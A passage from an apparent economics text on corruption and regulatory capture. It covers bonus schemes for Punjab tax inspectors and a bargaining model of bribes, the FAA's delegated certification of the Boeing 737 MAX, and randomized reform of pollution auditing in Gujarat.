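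A formula sets the tax by multiplying the area of the land and buildings by values from a table. This leaves the inspector little discretion on paper, but the team supplies the facts that go into the formula, and few people check them. The tax on a rented home is ten times the tax on one whose owner lives in it, and the tax on a commercial property is three to six times the tax on a residential one. An inspector can record a tenant's house as owner-occupied or a shop as a home, or leave a new building out of the handwritten register.

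Owners pay about 85% of the tax the department bills, so most of the cheating probably happens before the bill goes out. Surveyors working for the researchers measured thousands of properties and found that official values were on average 19% below the surveyors' estimates. Owners said that someone with a property like theirs would pay about 2,000 rupees ($20) a year in bribes, roughly half what they paid in tax.

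### Three ways to calculate a bonus

Public lotteries over two years assigned 218 of the 482 circles to one of three bonus schemes, and the rest served as a control group. In the simplest scheme, called Revenue, the three members of a team shared between 20 and 40% of everything the team collected above a benchmark, with an average of about 30% across circles. The researchers calculated each benchmark from the circle's revenue in earlier years and set it low enough for almost every team to beat. Each further rupee therefore earned the same bonus, whereas Wells Fargo's bankers had to reach a threshold by closing time. Owners pay the tax into a bank, so a team could not invent revenue as the bankers had invented accounts.

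The Revenue Plus scheme responded to the multitask problem described by Holmström and Milgrom. It used the same formula, but then adjusted bonuses using an independent survey's rankings of circles by taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments. Teams in the top third gained three-quarters of their base salary, and teams in the bottom third lost the same amount from their bonus. In the Flexible Bonus scheme, a committee of senior tax officials ranked the teams on criteria it chose.

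| Scheme | Total revenue compared with control circles, second year | Government's return on the bonuses, second year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 14% higher | 35 to 51% |
| Revenue Plus | 10% higher | 14 to 28% |
| Flexible Bonus | 6% higher (not statistically significant) | −14 to 0% |

Across the three schemes, revenue grew by about 41% over the two years, compared with 28% in the control circles. Taxpayers were slightly happier under Revenue Plus than under the other two schemes, but it raised less money. The Flexible Bonus did worst, and taxpayers in its circles rated the department's service slightly lower than the control group did.

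The comparison also helps separate the effect of higher income from the effect of a reward for each extra rupee collected. In the second year, the Revenue scheme and the Flexible Bonus each paid inspectors about 256,000 rupees on average. Only the Revenue scheme clearly raised collections, so the extra income alone probably did little.

### A few new taxpayers and many larger bribes

Most owners in the bonus circles paid no more tax than before. Nearly all the extra revenue came from a small number of properties that inspectors added to the register or revalued. A control circle had about 97 such changes over the two years, and a bonus circle had 83 more. Of these, 74 were new to the register, equal to about 3% of the taxable properties in a circle.

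More than half of the newly registered properties dated from before 2011, when the experiment began, and a third were over five years old. Inspectors seem to have already known about most of them and declared them once it paid to do so. They chose valuable properties, often commercial or rented. On average, the reassessed properties were taxed at close to their true value, unlike ordinary properties.

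The price of a bribe went up for everyone except the owners of reassessed properties, who did not report an increase. Other owners in the bonus circles put the going rate for a property like theirs 594 rupees higher than owners in the control circles did, an increase of about 32% from roughly 1,900 rupees. The size of this increase is uncertain because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Owners in the bonus circles also said that people had to pay bribes more often. The surveyors asked about similar properties because few people in a pilot survey would answer questions about their own bribes.

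### Why a bonus can raise the bribe

A simplified version of the researchers' bargaining model explains both results. Suppose an owner owes a tax $T$, and the collector would receive a share $r$ of it as a bonus. Hiding the tax costs the collector $c$, which covers the risk of punishment and any unease about being dishonest. If the collector reports the tax, the owner pays $T$ and the collector earns $rT$. If the collector hides it, the owner pays only a bribe $b$, and the collector nets $b - c$.

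The owner will pay at most $T$. The collector needs at least $rT + c$, to make up for the lost bonus and the cost of hiding. A deal is therefore possible only if

$$T \ge rT + c,$$

and if the two sides split the gain equally, the bribe falls halfway between their limits:

$$b = \frac{T + rT + c}{2}.$$

Suppose an owner owes 100 in tax and hiding it costs the collector 20. Without a bonus, the collector would accept any bribe above 20 and the owner would pay anything below 100, so they settle on the midpoint, 60. A 30% bonus raises the collector's minimum to 50 and the bribe to 75. The government still receives nothing, and the owner now compensates the collector for the lost bonus.

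If the hiding cost is 80, the bribe without a bonus is 90. The 30% bonus raises the minimum bribe the collector will accept to 110, which is more than the owner would save, so they make no deal and the owner pays the full tax.

| Cost of hiding | Bribe with no bonus | Bribe with a 30% bonus | Tax paid with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 75 | 0 |
| 50 | 75 | 90 | 0 |
| 80 | 90 | none | 100 |

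The effect on revenue therefore depends on how many deals were already close to breaking down and how much tax those owners owe. The effect on bribes depends on bargaining power. A collector who could already extract the whole 100 cannot ask for more, but an owner who had bargained the collector down to the minimum must cover the entire lost bonus.

Harder work by inspectors is a less likely explanation for the increase in revenue, because it would not explain the larger bribes and inspectors in the bonus circles did not report longer hours. They also spent more time in the office and less in the field, the opposite of what we would expect if they were searching harder for new buildings. The model oversimplifies by predicting that bribes disappear when a deal collapses, since the owners of reassessed properties still reported some.

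The model also assumes that a collector cannot demand more than the tax due. *Corruption in State Administration* (Søreide and Rose-Ackerman, 2017) distinguishes collusive corruption, where the official and the client both gain at the government's expense, from extortion, where the client pays to avoid harm. Large bonuses discourage collusion but can encourage extortion. A tax farmer who kept all the revenue ($r = 1$) would never accept a bribe to hide a tax, because no owner would offer more than the tax itself. However, the tax farmer would gain by overcharging owners.

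Overcharging seems to have been uncommon in Punjab. Appeals against assessments were rare, and a check of 22 circles found no meaningful difference between those with bonuses and those without. Khan and colleagues suggest that modern inspectors have less power than the old tax farmers did. Many of the people they tax are richer and better connected, and can have a troublesome inspector transferred.

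### The value of a job and the chance of losing it

A government can also raise the cost of hiding. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, treated a public job as something valuable that a corrupt official stands to lose. Let $V$ be how much more the job is worth than the official's next-best alternative, and $p$ the chance that taking a bribe leads to detection and dismissal. The official stays honest if

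$$pV > b.$$

Higher wages raise $V$, and more auditing raises $p$. An official can also post a bond and lose it for misconduct, much as the manager in Myerson's example had to put up personal wealth.

Since the condition multiplies the chance of detection by the value of the job, changing one achieves little when the other is close to zero. In the Punjab model, $pV$ is part of the hiding cost $c$. If the job is worth 1,000 and the chance of detection is 2%, then $c$ is 20 and the bribe on a tax of 100, with no bonus, is 60. Doubling the value of the job raises $c$ to 40 and the bribe to 70, and the owner still pays no tax. At the original job value, the deal ends only when the chance of detection passes 10%. The relevant bribe in the condition is the largest one the owner would offer, here 100, because a collector who would refuse 60 can hold out for more.

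Stricter control can thus raise the price of the bribes that remain. Søreide and Rose-Ackerman make the same point about licences and permits, where some applicants who cannot qualify honestly will pay officials extra for the added risk. Officials who keep taking bribes may earn more than before.

*The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) tested these ideas using the prices that public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic supplies. These supplies differ little in quality, so a high price may be a sign of a kickback. During the first nine months of a crackdown in 1996 and 1997, prices fell by 15%. They then rose, but stayed 10% below their level before the crackdown.

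Wages made no difference to prices at the height of the crackdown. Later, when auditing had eased to an intermediate level, a 10% higher wage was associated with prices at least 2% lower. This is roughly what the condition predicts. Wages matter most at intermediate levels of auditing, because even a badly paid official has too much to lose when detection is almost certain, and a well-paid one has little to fear when nobody checks. The evidence is weaker than Punjab's because neither the wages nor the crackdown were randomly assigned. But it supports the advice in U4's *Pay for honesty lessons on wages and corruption from public hospitals*, a policy brief on Latin America, that pay rises are likely to fail where officials go unpunished and work best alongside audits and prosecution.

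Benjamin Olken, one of the researchers behind the Punjab experiments, had earlier tested audits alone. His *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages building roads with public money. In randomly chosen villages, the chance of a government audit rose from 4% to 100%. According to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, to measure theft, engineers took core samples from the finished roads and built roads of their own to calibrate the method. Olken then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village reported spending.

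Guaranteeing an audit cut the share of missing spending by eight percentage points, which more than justified the cost. Olken also encouraged villagers to monitor the projects. This reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of spending. Unpaid workers have a personal reason to complain, but the loss from a thin layer of gravel is spread across the whole village, so each villager has less reason to report it.

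Villagers may also leave monitoring to the auditors. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalyzed the experiment and found that villagers' participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but not in audited villages. A government that adds audits may therefore lose some of the scrutiny villagers were providing for free, and audits do little good if the auditors are dishonest, as many pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were.

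### Better postings as a reward

Bonuses are expensive, and civil service rules often forbid them. *Making Moves Matter* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken 2019) reports a second experiment in Punjab, run from 2013 to 2015, that rewarded inspectors with a choice of where to work. Each group of inspectors covered about ten circles in the same metropolitan area, and each inspector ranked the circles in their group. At the end of the year, the inspector whose circle had improved most got their first choice, the next best got their favourite of the remaining circles, and so on.

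Economists call this procedure a serial dictatorship, and it is strategy-proof. An inspector's ranking decides only which of the remaining circles they receive, so they gain nothing by misstating it. However, the scheme doesn't motivate all inspectors equally. An inspector whose favourite circle nobody else wants will get it anyway and has no reason to try harder. About half the inspectors ranked their current circle first, so many of them aimed to avoid being moved.

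In the first year, inspectors who knew their posting would depend on their performance collected about 5% more than the control group, so their revenue grew 41% faster. Inspectors who joined in the second year collected nearly 10% more, and their revenue grew 30% faster. That was about three-quarters of the effect of the best bonus scheme, and it was achieved without paying bonuses.

Repeating the scheme brought no further gain. By the end of the second year, circles that had taken part only in the first were about 12% ahead of circles that had never taken part, even though the incentive had ended. Circles that took part in both years were only about 4% ahead. The 2019 paper offers several possible reasons. Some inspectors may have learned what their colleagues wanted and realized that they had little to compete for. Some had just moved and did not yet know their new circles. Others may have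 been discouraged by having to earn the same posting again. A simpler explanation accounts for the first group's lasting gain: a property usually continues to be taxed once an inspector has put it on the register.

Khan and colleagues did not report what happened to bribes in this trial. The bargaining model suggests that they would have risen, since an inspector who hides a tax gives up some chance of a good posting and will want compensation. The prize may also have included bribes, because circles differ in their opportunities for corruption as well as in how easy the work is. The most successful inspectors tended to choose circles with fewer but more valuable properties. Bribes there seem to have been a smaller share of property value, though not necessarily smaller in rupees.

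### What counts as success

In purely financial terms, the bonuses were a modest success. In the second year they cost 108 million rupees and brought in an extra 125 to 141 million, so the government kept between 17 and 33 million. The long-run gain could be larger, since the owners of newly registered properties should keep paying tax after the bonuses stop.

Khan and colleagues argue that this net revenue can also be used to measure the benefit to society. A larger bribe moves money from an owner to a collector, which leaves society no richer or poorer if a rupee is worth the same to both. When the bonus is just enough to end a deal, the owner and collector were almost indifferent between bribing and paying the tax, so they lose little, while the government gains the tax minus the bonus.

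The argument is sound on its assumptions, but a government has good reasons to reject them. The researchers' figures imply that the average tax per property rose by about 350 rupees, while the going bribe rose by 594. If most owners paid the going rate, collectors gained more from bribes than the treasury gained from tax, even before counting their bonuses. This is a real possibility, but the size of the bribe increase and the number of owners who paid it are too uncertain to establish it. Søreide and Rose-Ackerman note that bribes also attract unscrupulous people into public service and make citizens more willing to offer bribes elsewhere.

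The opposite mistake is to judge a reform only by whether it reduces corruption. *Corruption* (Banerjee, Mullainathan and Hanna, 2012) defines corruption as an official breaking a rule for private gain. By that definition, a government could end corruption by abolishing the rules, for instance by letting collectors legally keep whatever they could extract. But governments make rules to achieve other goals, such as giving hospital beds to the sick or taxing properties according to their value.

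Officials' fear of appearing corrupt can also cost money. Banerjee and colleagues discuss a study of Italian government purchasing, in which some offices paid over 50% more than others for identical goods. When an official supplier with published prices became available, the offices that switched to it were those that had been paying the most, and they were also among the most closely monitored. The study's explanation is that many officials had been overpaying to avoid suspicion of a corrupt bargain, and that buying from the official supplier needed no justification.

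A reasonable test of a property tax is how many owners pay what they owe and how much the others pay in bribes to avoid it. By that test, the bonuses did some good for a few dozen properties per circle and probably some harm for many of the rest. The tax department could not have learned this from its own records, which showed only that revenue had gone up. It took an independent survey of some 16,000 properties to reveal the effects on owners. Khan and colleagues recommend using large bonuses for short periods, such as during a general revaluation, when the government most needs collectors to reveal what they know, and combining them with audits and penalties for collusion. In the model, audits make more deals collapse, but owners whose deals survive pay even larger bribes, so a government that follows this advice would need to keep surveying owners.

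## Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration: how a regulator is captured

Regulatory capture seldom requires cash payments like those that collectors in Punjab took for hiding a tax. Officials can come to serve the industry they regulate because they hope to work in it, depend on it for information, or report to managers who want good relations with it. Congressional investigators blamed capture for the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

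The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety in the United States, approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some conditions, and Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air. That sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Each time, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control and the plane crashed. Before the first crash, most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

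### Company employees who act for the agency

The FAA approves each new design with a type certificate and each finished plane with an airworthiness certificate. It delegates much of the work behind both to the manufacturers' own employees, who check designs and planes against the agency's rules. These delegates have two principals, the agency and the company, and the company pays and supervises them.

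The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains why regulators around the world delegate certification work to manufacturers. A manufacturer's engineers know the product better than any outsider, aircraft have become more complex, and agencies have limited staff. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The system also seemed safe, as American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018.

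Before 2005, the FAA appointed delegates individually, and each had a contact at the agency who oversaw their work. It then began authorising whole companies to choose and manage their delegates. Boeing had about 1,500 delegates, overseen by an FAA office with about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Boeing put managers and advisers between its delegates and the agency, which spared the FAA's engineers many queries but cut them off from informal warnings. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that delegates used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, but that this check had gone.

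The FAA was supposed to review new and safety-critical designs itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, but by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. Reviewing the safety documents for MCAS was one of the tasks the FAA first kept and later delegated. A month before the agency approved the plane, unions representing its engineers warned that it was unrealistic to expect a company with so much money at stake to always judge its own designs correctly.

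### Pressure, silence and overruled engineers

Democratic staff wrote both the House report and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), which relies on accounts from seven engineers and managers from the FAA and industry. The reports have a political slant, and some of the whistleblowers had been in disputes with their employers. But the House investigators also had internal Boeing records, and a panel of aviation authorities from several countries made similar criticisms of the delegation and staffing.

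In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who replied reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021 an FAA inquiry at Boeing found similar concerns among 35% of respondents. The Senate report describes the same conflict at GE Aviation, where Richard Kucera, who inspected engines on the FAA's behalf, found 20 to 30 discrepancies in a new one. Kucera said that GE threatened to fire him for endangering the schedule. GE then tried to make him responsible for getting another engine through the inspections he was supposed to judge.

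Delegates also knew things about MCAS that the FAA did not.

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The House investigators found no evidence that any of the four delegates who knew of the test told the agency.
- In 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate concurred. Boeing's lawyers later argued that the team had simply decided to keep the name MCAS, but the record shows that it meant to do so only inside the company.
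- In 2016, a delegate asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing concluded that this violated no real requirement, made minor adjustments and did not pass the concern on.

Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid simulator training for MAX pilots, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required it. Delegates who kept their doubts to themselves did not always break a rule, because they had to judge whether a design complied but had no general duty to report concerns.

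The FAA also failed to use information it had. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail surface at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA's training specialists to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The specialists agreed without knowing about the redesign. FAA test pilots in another office knew about it but did not tell them.

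In other cases, FAA engineers had the information but their managers overruled them. Fragments from an exploding engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, and in January 2017 an expert panel found that Boeing's approach to complying with the rule on this hazard fell below the minimum level of safety. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, opposed accepting it. The responsible manager replied that the agency had followed its rules and procedures, and let the approval stand.

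Boeing also removed copper foil that protected the wings of its 787 from lightning. The FAA office overseeing Boeing rejected the change in February 2019 because it increased the risk of a fuel tank igniting. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. By the time Boeing sought approval, it had built about 40 sets of wings without the foil, so a refusal would have been very expensive.

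Managers are entitled to overrule specialists, who can be too cautious, and neither the cable nor the foil played any part in the MAX crashes. However, the House investigators found no persuasive reply to the 18 officials. Michael Dostert, an FAA engineer, told the Senate committee that the agency promoted managers who supported manufacturers. He also said that senior executives' bonuses depended partly on meeting industry schedules, which he had heard from someone he considered reliable.

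### Concentrated gains and dispersed losses

George Stigler gave the classic economic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, much as they buy other things they need. One example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, an agency separate from the FAA that controlled airline routes and fares. It had not let a new major airline enter the market since 1938, which suited the existing ones.

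Suppose a looser rule would save one manufacturer $50 million and cost each of 100 million passengers $1. The rule would do more harm than good, but the manufacturer would spend up to $50 million to get it, while few passengers would give up an afternoon to save a dollar. Officials would therefore hear constantly from the manufacturer and almost never from passengers. Indonesian villagers likewise didn't report thin gravel on their roads because each of them had too little to gain from complaining.

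Safety fits this account only partly. Each passenger bears a tiny risk before a crash, but the loss afterwards falls on a few hundred families, who have a strong reason to organise. Relatives of the MAX victims campaigned for the reforms that Congress passed in 2020. The crashes and the grounding also cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so lax regulation badly hurt its shareholders. But managers respond to what they expect to gain at the time. In 2016 Boeing gave the chief engineer of the MAX programme restricted stock after the plane's first flight, partly for keeping to schedule.

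### What it costs to prevent silence

Stigler did not explain why elected politicians would tolerate a regulator that served someone else. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) and Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) answered that the regulator knows things the politicians do not. In their model, Congress is the principal, the firm is the agent, and the regulator is between them. The regulator sometimes finds evidence about the firm, which it can hide but cannot forge.

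Suppose a regulator finds that a design needs a change, and the firm would gain $R$ if nobody else found out. The firm can offer favours or a future job, but these usually cost the firm more than they are worth to the regulator. If only a fraction $k$ of what the firm spends reaches the regulator, silence can bring the regulator at most $kR$. A reward $w$ for disclosure therefore prevents silence if

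$$w \ge kR.$$

If $R$ is $10 million and $k$ is 5%, the reward must be at least $500,000. With a cash bribe like those in Punjab, $k$ would be close to 1, and the necessary reward would be close to $10 million.

| Situation | $R$ | $k$ | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | $10 million | 5% | $500,000 |
| A cooling-off period makes future jobs less valuable | $10 million | 2.5% | $250,000 |
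| The regulator reviews the design before production | $4 million | 5% | $200,000 |
| Both of these safeguards | $4 million | 2.5% | $100,000 |
| Two regulators hold the same evidence | $10 million | 5% | $250,000 each |

A $500,000 reward may be worth paying if a hidden defect would cause $30 million of harm, but few civil services could offer it. Officials might also exaggerate faults to earn the reward. The model excludes this problem because it assumes that nobody can forge evidence.

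Suppose instead that disclosure is worth $100,000 to an official in professional pride and career prospects. The official will then report any fault that the firm would gain less than $2 million by hiding, but the firm can buy silence about anything bigger. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2015 that the problems the FAA found with its delegates were often minor, such as paperwork errors. The inspector general blamed poor guidance and data, which may be the whole explanation, but a captured agency would produce the same pattern.

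A cooling-off period, which bars officials from working for the industry for some time after they leave, lowers $k$. The stakes, $R$, depend partly on timing, because a design change costs much less before production starts. Boeing raised the stakes for the FAA's managers by building wings without foil before asking permission. Laffont and Tirole studied monopolies, where $R$ is the extra profit a firm makes if the regulator hides how low the firm's costs are. Congress can shrink that profit by reimbursing more of the firm's actual costs, but the firm then has less reason to economise.

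Removing the official's discretion also lowers $R$. If a rule required two sensors for any system that could override the pilots, Boeing would gain little from a sympathetic official. But fixed rules waste the official's expertise and may not suit the next design. The 2020 reform law took a middle course by barring the FAA from delegating work on safety-critical features until it had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react.

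A firm must pay more to silence several regulators than to silence one. To give each of $n$ regulators at least $w$, the firm must spend $nw/k$, which is not worthwhile once $w$ reaches $kR/n$. But this works only if each regulator has all the evidence and the regulators do not bargain with the firm as a group. Different FAA offices knew different things about MCAS, so having several of them gave little protection. Foreign regulators were more independent, and China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

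Under the model, the delegates at Boeing appear to have been in a worse position than the officials above them. A company can threaten a delegate as well as offer favours, and dismissing an engineer may do the company little harm but end the engineer's career, so $k$ can be greater than 1. The reward for disclosure was also small, since delegates often had no duty to disclose. If Dostert was right about promotions, the reward for some FAA managers was negative.

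### Officials who later join the industry

Researchers can measure future jobs more easily than any other favour that firms offer regulators. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied American patent examiners, some of whom leave to work for firms whose applications they used to judge. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other likely employers, and it was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The resulting patents were cited less often by later ones, which suggests that they were of lower quality.

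Friendship between an examiner and one firm could explain leniency towards that firm, but it less easily explains leniency towards other firms that might have offered the examiner a job. The study does not show that anyone made a deal. An examiner who wants to keep job options open can be a little generous to every firm that might be hiring, without any agreement.

The prospect of a job outside government can also make officials tougher. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. On balance, lawyers who went on to private law firms had enforced the rules more aggressively. A law firm that wants a good litigator can learn more from a hard-fought case than from a lenient settlement.

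The revolving door probably strengthens enforcement if employers want skill that officials can display only by being strict, and weakens it if they want goodwill or help in getting approvals. Long cooling-off periods remove both incentives and may also discourage experts from joining the agency, which would be a serious problem for the FAA because it is short of senior engineers.

The FAA had its own revolving door. Ali Bahrami ran the FAA directorate in charge of certifying the 787, left in 2013 for a trade association of aircraft manufacturers, and returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of aviation safety. His career is consistent with either effect and does not show that he did anyone a favour.

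### Other explanations for the 737 MAX

An honest regulator can also approve a dangerous plane if the manufacturer deceives it. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Department of Justice that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged. Deception explains much of what happened with MCAS, including its absence from the manual, but not the rudder cable or the foil, where the agency's own engineers had identified the problem.

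A shortage of experts is another strong explanation. The FAA had about two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work. Joe Jacobsen, a former FAA engineer, estimated that six to eight of the agency's experienced engineers would have spotted the flaw in MCAS if anyone had briefed them on it. An understaffed agency may delegate too much without wanting to please anyone. But Michael Collins, another former FAA engineer, pointed out that the agency had certified the 757, 767 and 777 with even fewer engineers, who supervised the delegates directly. So how the FAA used its engineers probably mattered as well as how many it had.

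Congress also pushed for faster approvals. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry on improving certification. The resulting advisory committee, which Bahrami co-chaired with a Boeing manager, recommended changes that led the agency to expand delegation. An official who approved planes quickly may therefore have been doing what Congress wanted. This fits poorly with the three-level model, which assumes that Congress acts for the public and only the regulator can be influenced. If the industry also influences Congress, Congress has little reason to reward disclosure. Congressional staff wrote both major reports, and they had an obvious reason to dwell on the agency's failures rather than on the laws behind them.

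These explanations overlap, since a short-staffed agency is easier to deceive and more dependent on the industry. The evidence for capture is strongest where managers overruled engineers who knew the facts. It is weaker for MCAS, which nobody at the FAA seems to have fully understood. But the delegates who knew about the 10-second test were acting for the FAA. If they count as part of the regulator, their silence about MCAS was also a form of capture.

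### Inspecting in alternate weeks

The FAA took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, when the 787 had production problems. The FAA (2025) announced that Boeing would regain part of this authority from 29 September 2025, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" over eight months, whether Boeing or the agency was inspecting. Boeing regained full authority on 20 July.

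The comparison was a reasonable test of whether Boeing's inspectors were far too lenient. If planes of similar quality came off the line every week and Boeing's inspectors found half as many faults as the FAA's, the agency would have had good reason to refuse. The test would be less reliable if Boeing could choose which planes to finish in which week.

Similar averages do not show that Boeing's inspectors caught the same faults on the same plane. Showing that would require a backcheck, in which a second inspector independently repeats the first one's work. Averages also provide little evidence about rare faults. Suppose each side certifies 200 planes, and one plane in 100 has a serious fault that a careful inspector would catch and a lenient one would let through. Lenient inspectors would find none of these faults. Careful inspectors would find two on average, but about 13% of the time they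 would also find none, because none of their planes had the fault.

Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing results and would return its authority if they matched. This gave the company a strong reason to inspect strictly during the trial, so the results may not predict how it will behave under schedule pressure two years later. That matters because production is rising. After a panel blew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month. The limit had risen to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said the aim was not to soften the rules but "to be more collaborative" (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). Collaboration may give the FAA more information, but it can also be an early sign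 of capture.

Matching the FAA's inspectors is a modest standard, because the FAA itself was issuing every MAX airworthiness certificate when Alaska Airlines received the plane that lost its panel. The bolts that should have held the panel were missing, and the cabin wall hid the places where they belonged. This supports one of the agency's arguments for giving the authority back, that its inspectors can do more good by watching earlier stages of assembly. They will have to keep watching those stages, because the final check cannot reveal a fault that is already hidden.

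The trial also compared only finished planes with their approved design, so it could not have exposed MCAS. A perfectly built MAX would have had the same dangerous software. The FAA performed or directly reviewed significant work on the design of the MAX 7, a smaller version, including its flight controls, pilot alerts and other safety-critical areas, before approving it in August 2026 (FAA, 2026). The process took almost a decade, partly because Boeing had to change the design.

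## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: changing who chooses and pays the inspector

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution for the government. This gave them much the same power over the auditors as Boeing has over the employees who inspect its planes for the FAA. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported a two-year experiment in which the factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. False reports fell by 80%, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution.

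### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995, farmers sued the Gujarat state government for letting industry dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering the most polluting kinds of plant to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor. The audits were meant to help the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which had too few inspectors for the about 20,000 plants it regulated.

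A proper audit required a visit in each of three seasons, samples of waste water and chimney gas, and laboratory analysis. For a textile plant, such an audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800). But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

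The court had tried to prevent this. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But hardly anyone checked the measurements, so auditors risked little by filing false reports. The three-year limit did not help much, because an auditor known to be lenient could easily find other clients.

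Everyone involved thought the system worked badly. The board did little with the audit reports because it considered them unreliable, and industry then cited this inaction when it asked the court to abolish the audits.

The researchers paid engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements at plants under the old system, to find out how false the reports were. For particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit and only 7% above it. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all the pollutants, 85% of the auditors' readings were within the limits, compared with 56% of the engineers' readings, so about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely reported compliance.

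The backcheck readings did not cluster just below the limit, as they would have if plants had been aiming just under it or a captured regulator had set the limit to suit them. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who lied only to hide violations would have no reason to make a clean plant look worse, so many auditors were probably writing down a plausible number without measuring anything.

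### Four changes

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in the textile industry. Working with the board, the researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of a proper audit and leave a small profit.
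- Each reading had a 20% chance of a backcheck. Engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made the repeat visits unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor's.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

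The new system cut false reports of compliance from 29% of readings to about 5%, but did not end them. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while only 14% of backchecks fell in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. A comparison of the same firms using only readings with a matching backcheck pointed the same way, but it had far fewer readings and was not statistically significant. The main result helps to rule out the possibility that the new system simply attracted more honest firms or that its higher fees let firms afford better work, because a more honest or better equipped firm should have reported more accurately under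 both systems. Replacing dishonest auditors would therefore have achieved little if the new ones had also depended on the plants for work.

### The auditor's choice

A simple model shows why the same firm might lie for one plant and tell the truth about another. The numbers below are illustrative.

Let $V$ be the value of an auditor's licence, meaning the profit the auditor expects from all future audits. Under the old system, an honest report about a dirty plant loses the client's future business, worth $F$. A lie leads to the loss of the licence with probability $q$. Honesty is the better choice only if

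$$qV \ge F.$$

Suppose an auditor's licence is worth 200,000 rupees, the client's future business is worth 15,000, and a false report carries a 1% chance of losing the licence. An honest report that loses the client then costs the auditor 15,000 rupees, while a false one costs 2,000 on average, so the auditor lies even without a bribe.

Under the new system, the plant cannot dismiss or rehire the auditor, so $F$ disappears. The plant must offer a bribe $b$ instead. If $p$ is the chance of a backcheck, and a backcheck that exposes a lie always costs the auditor the licence, then lying pays only if

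$$b > pV.$$

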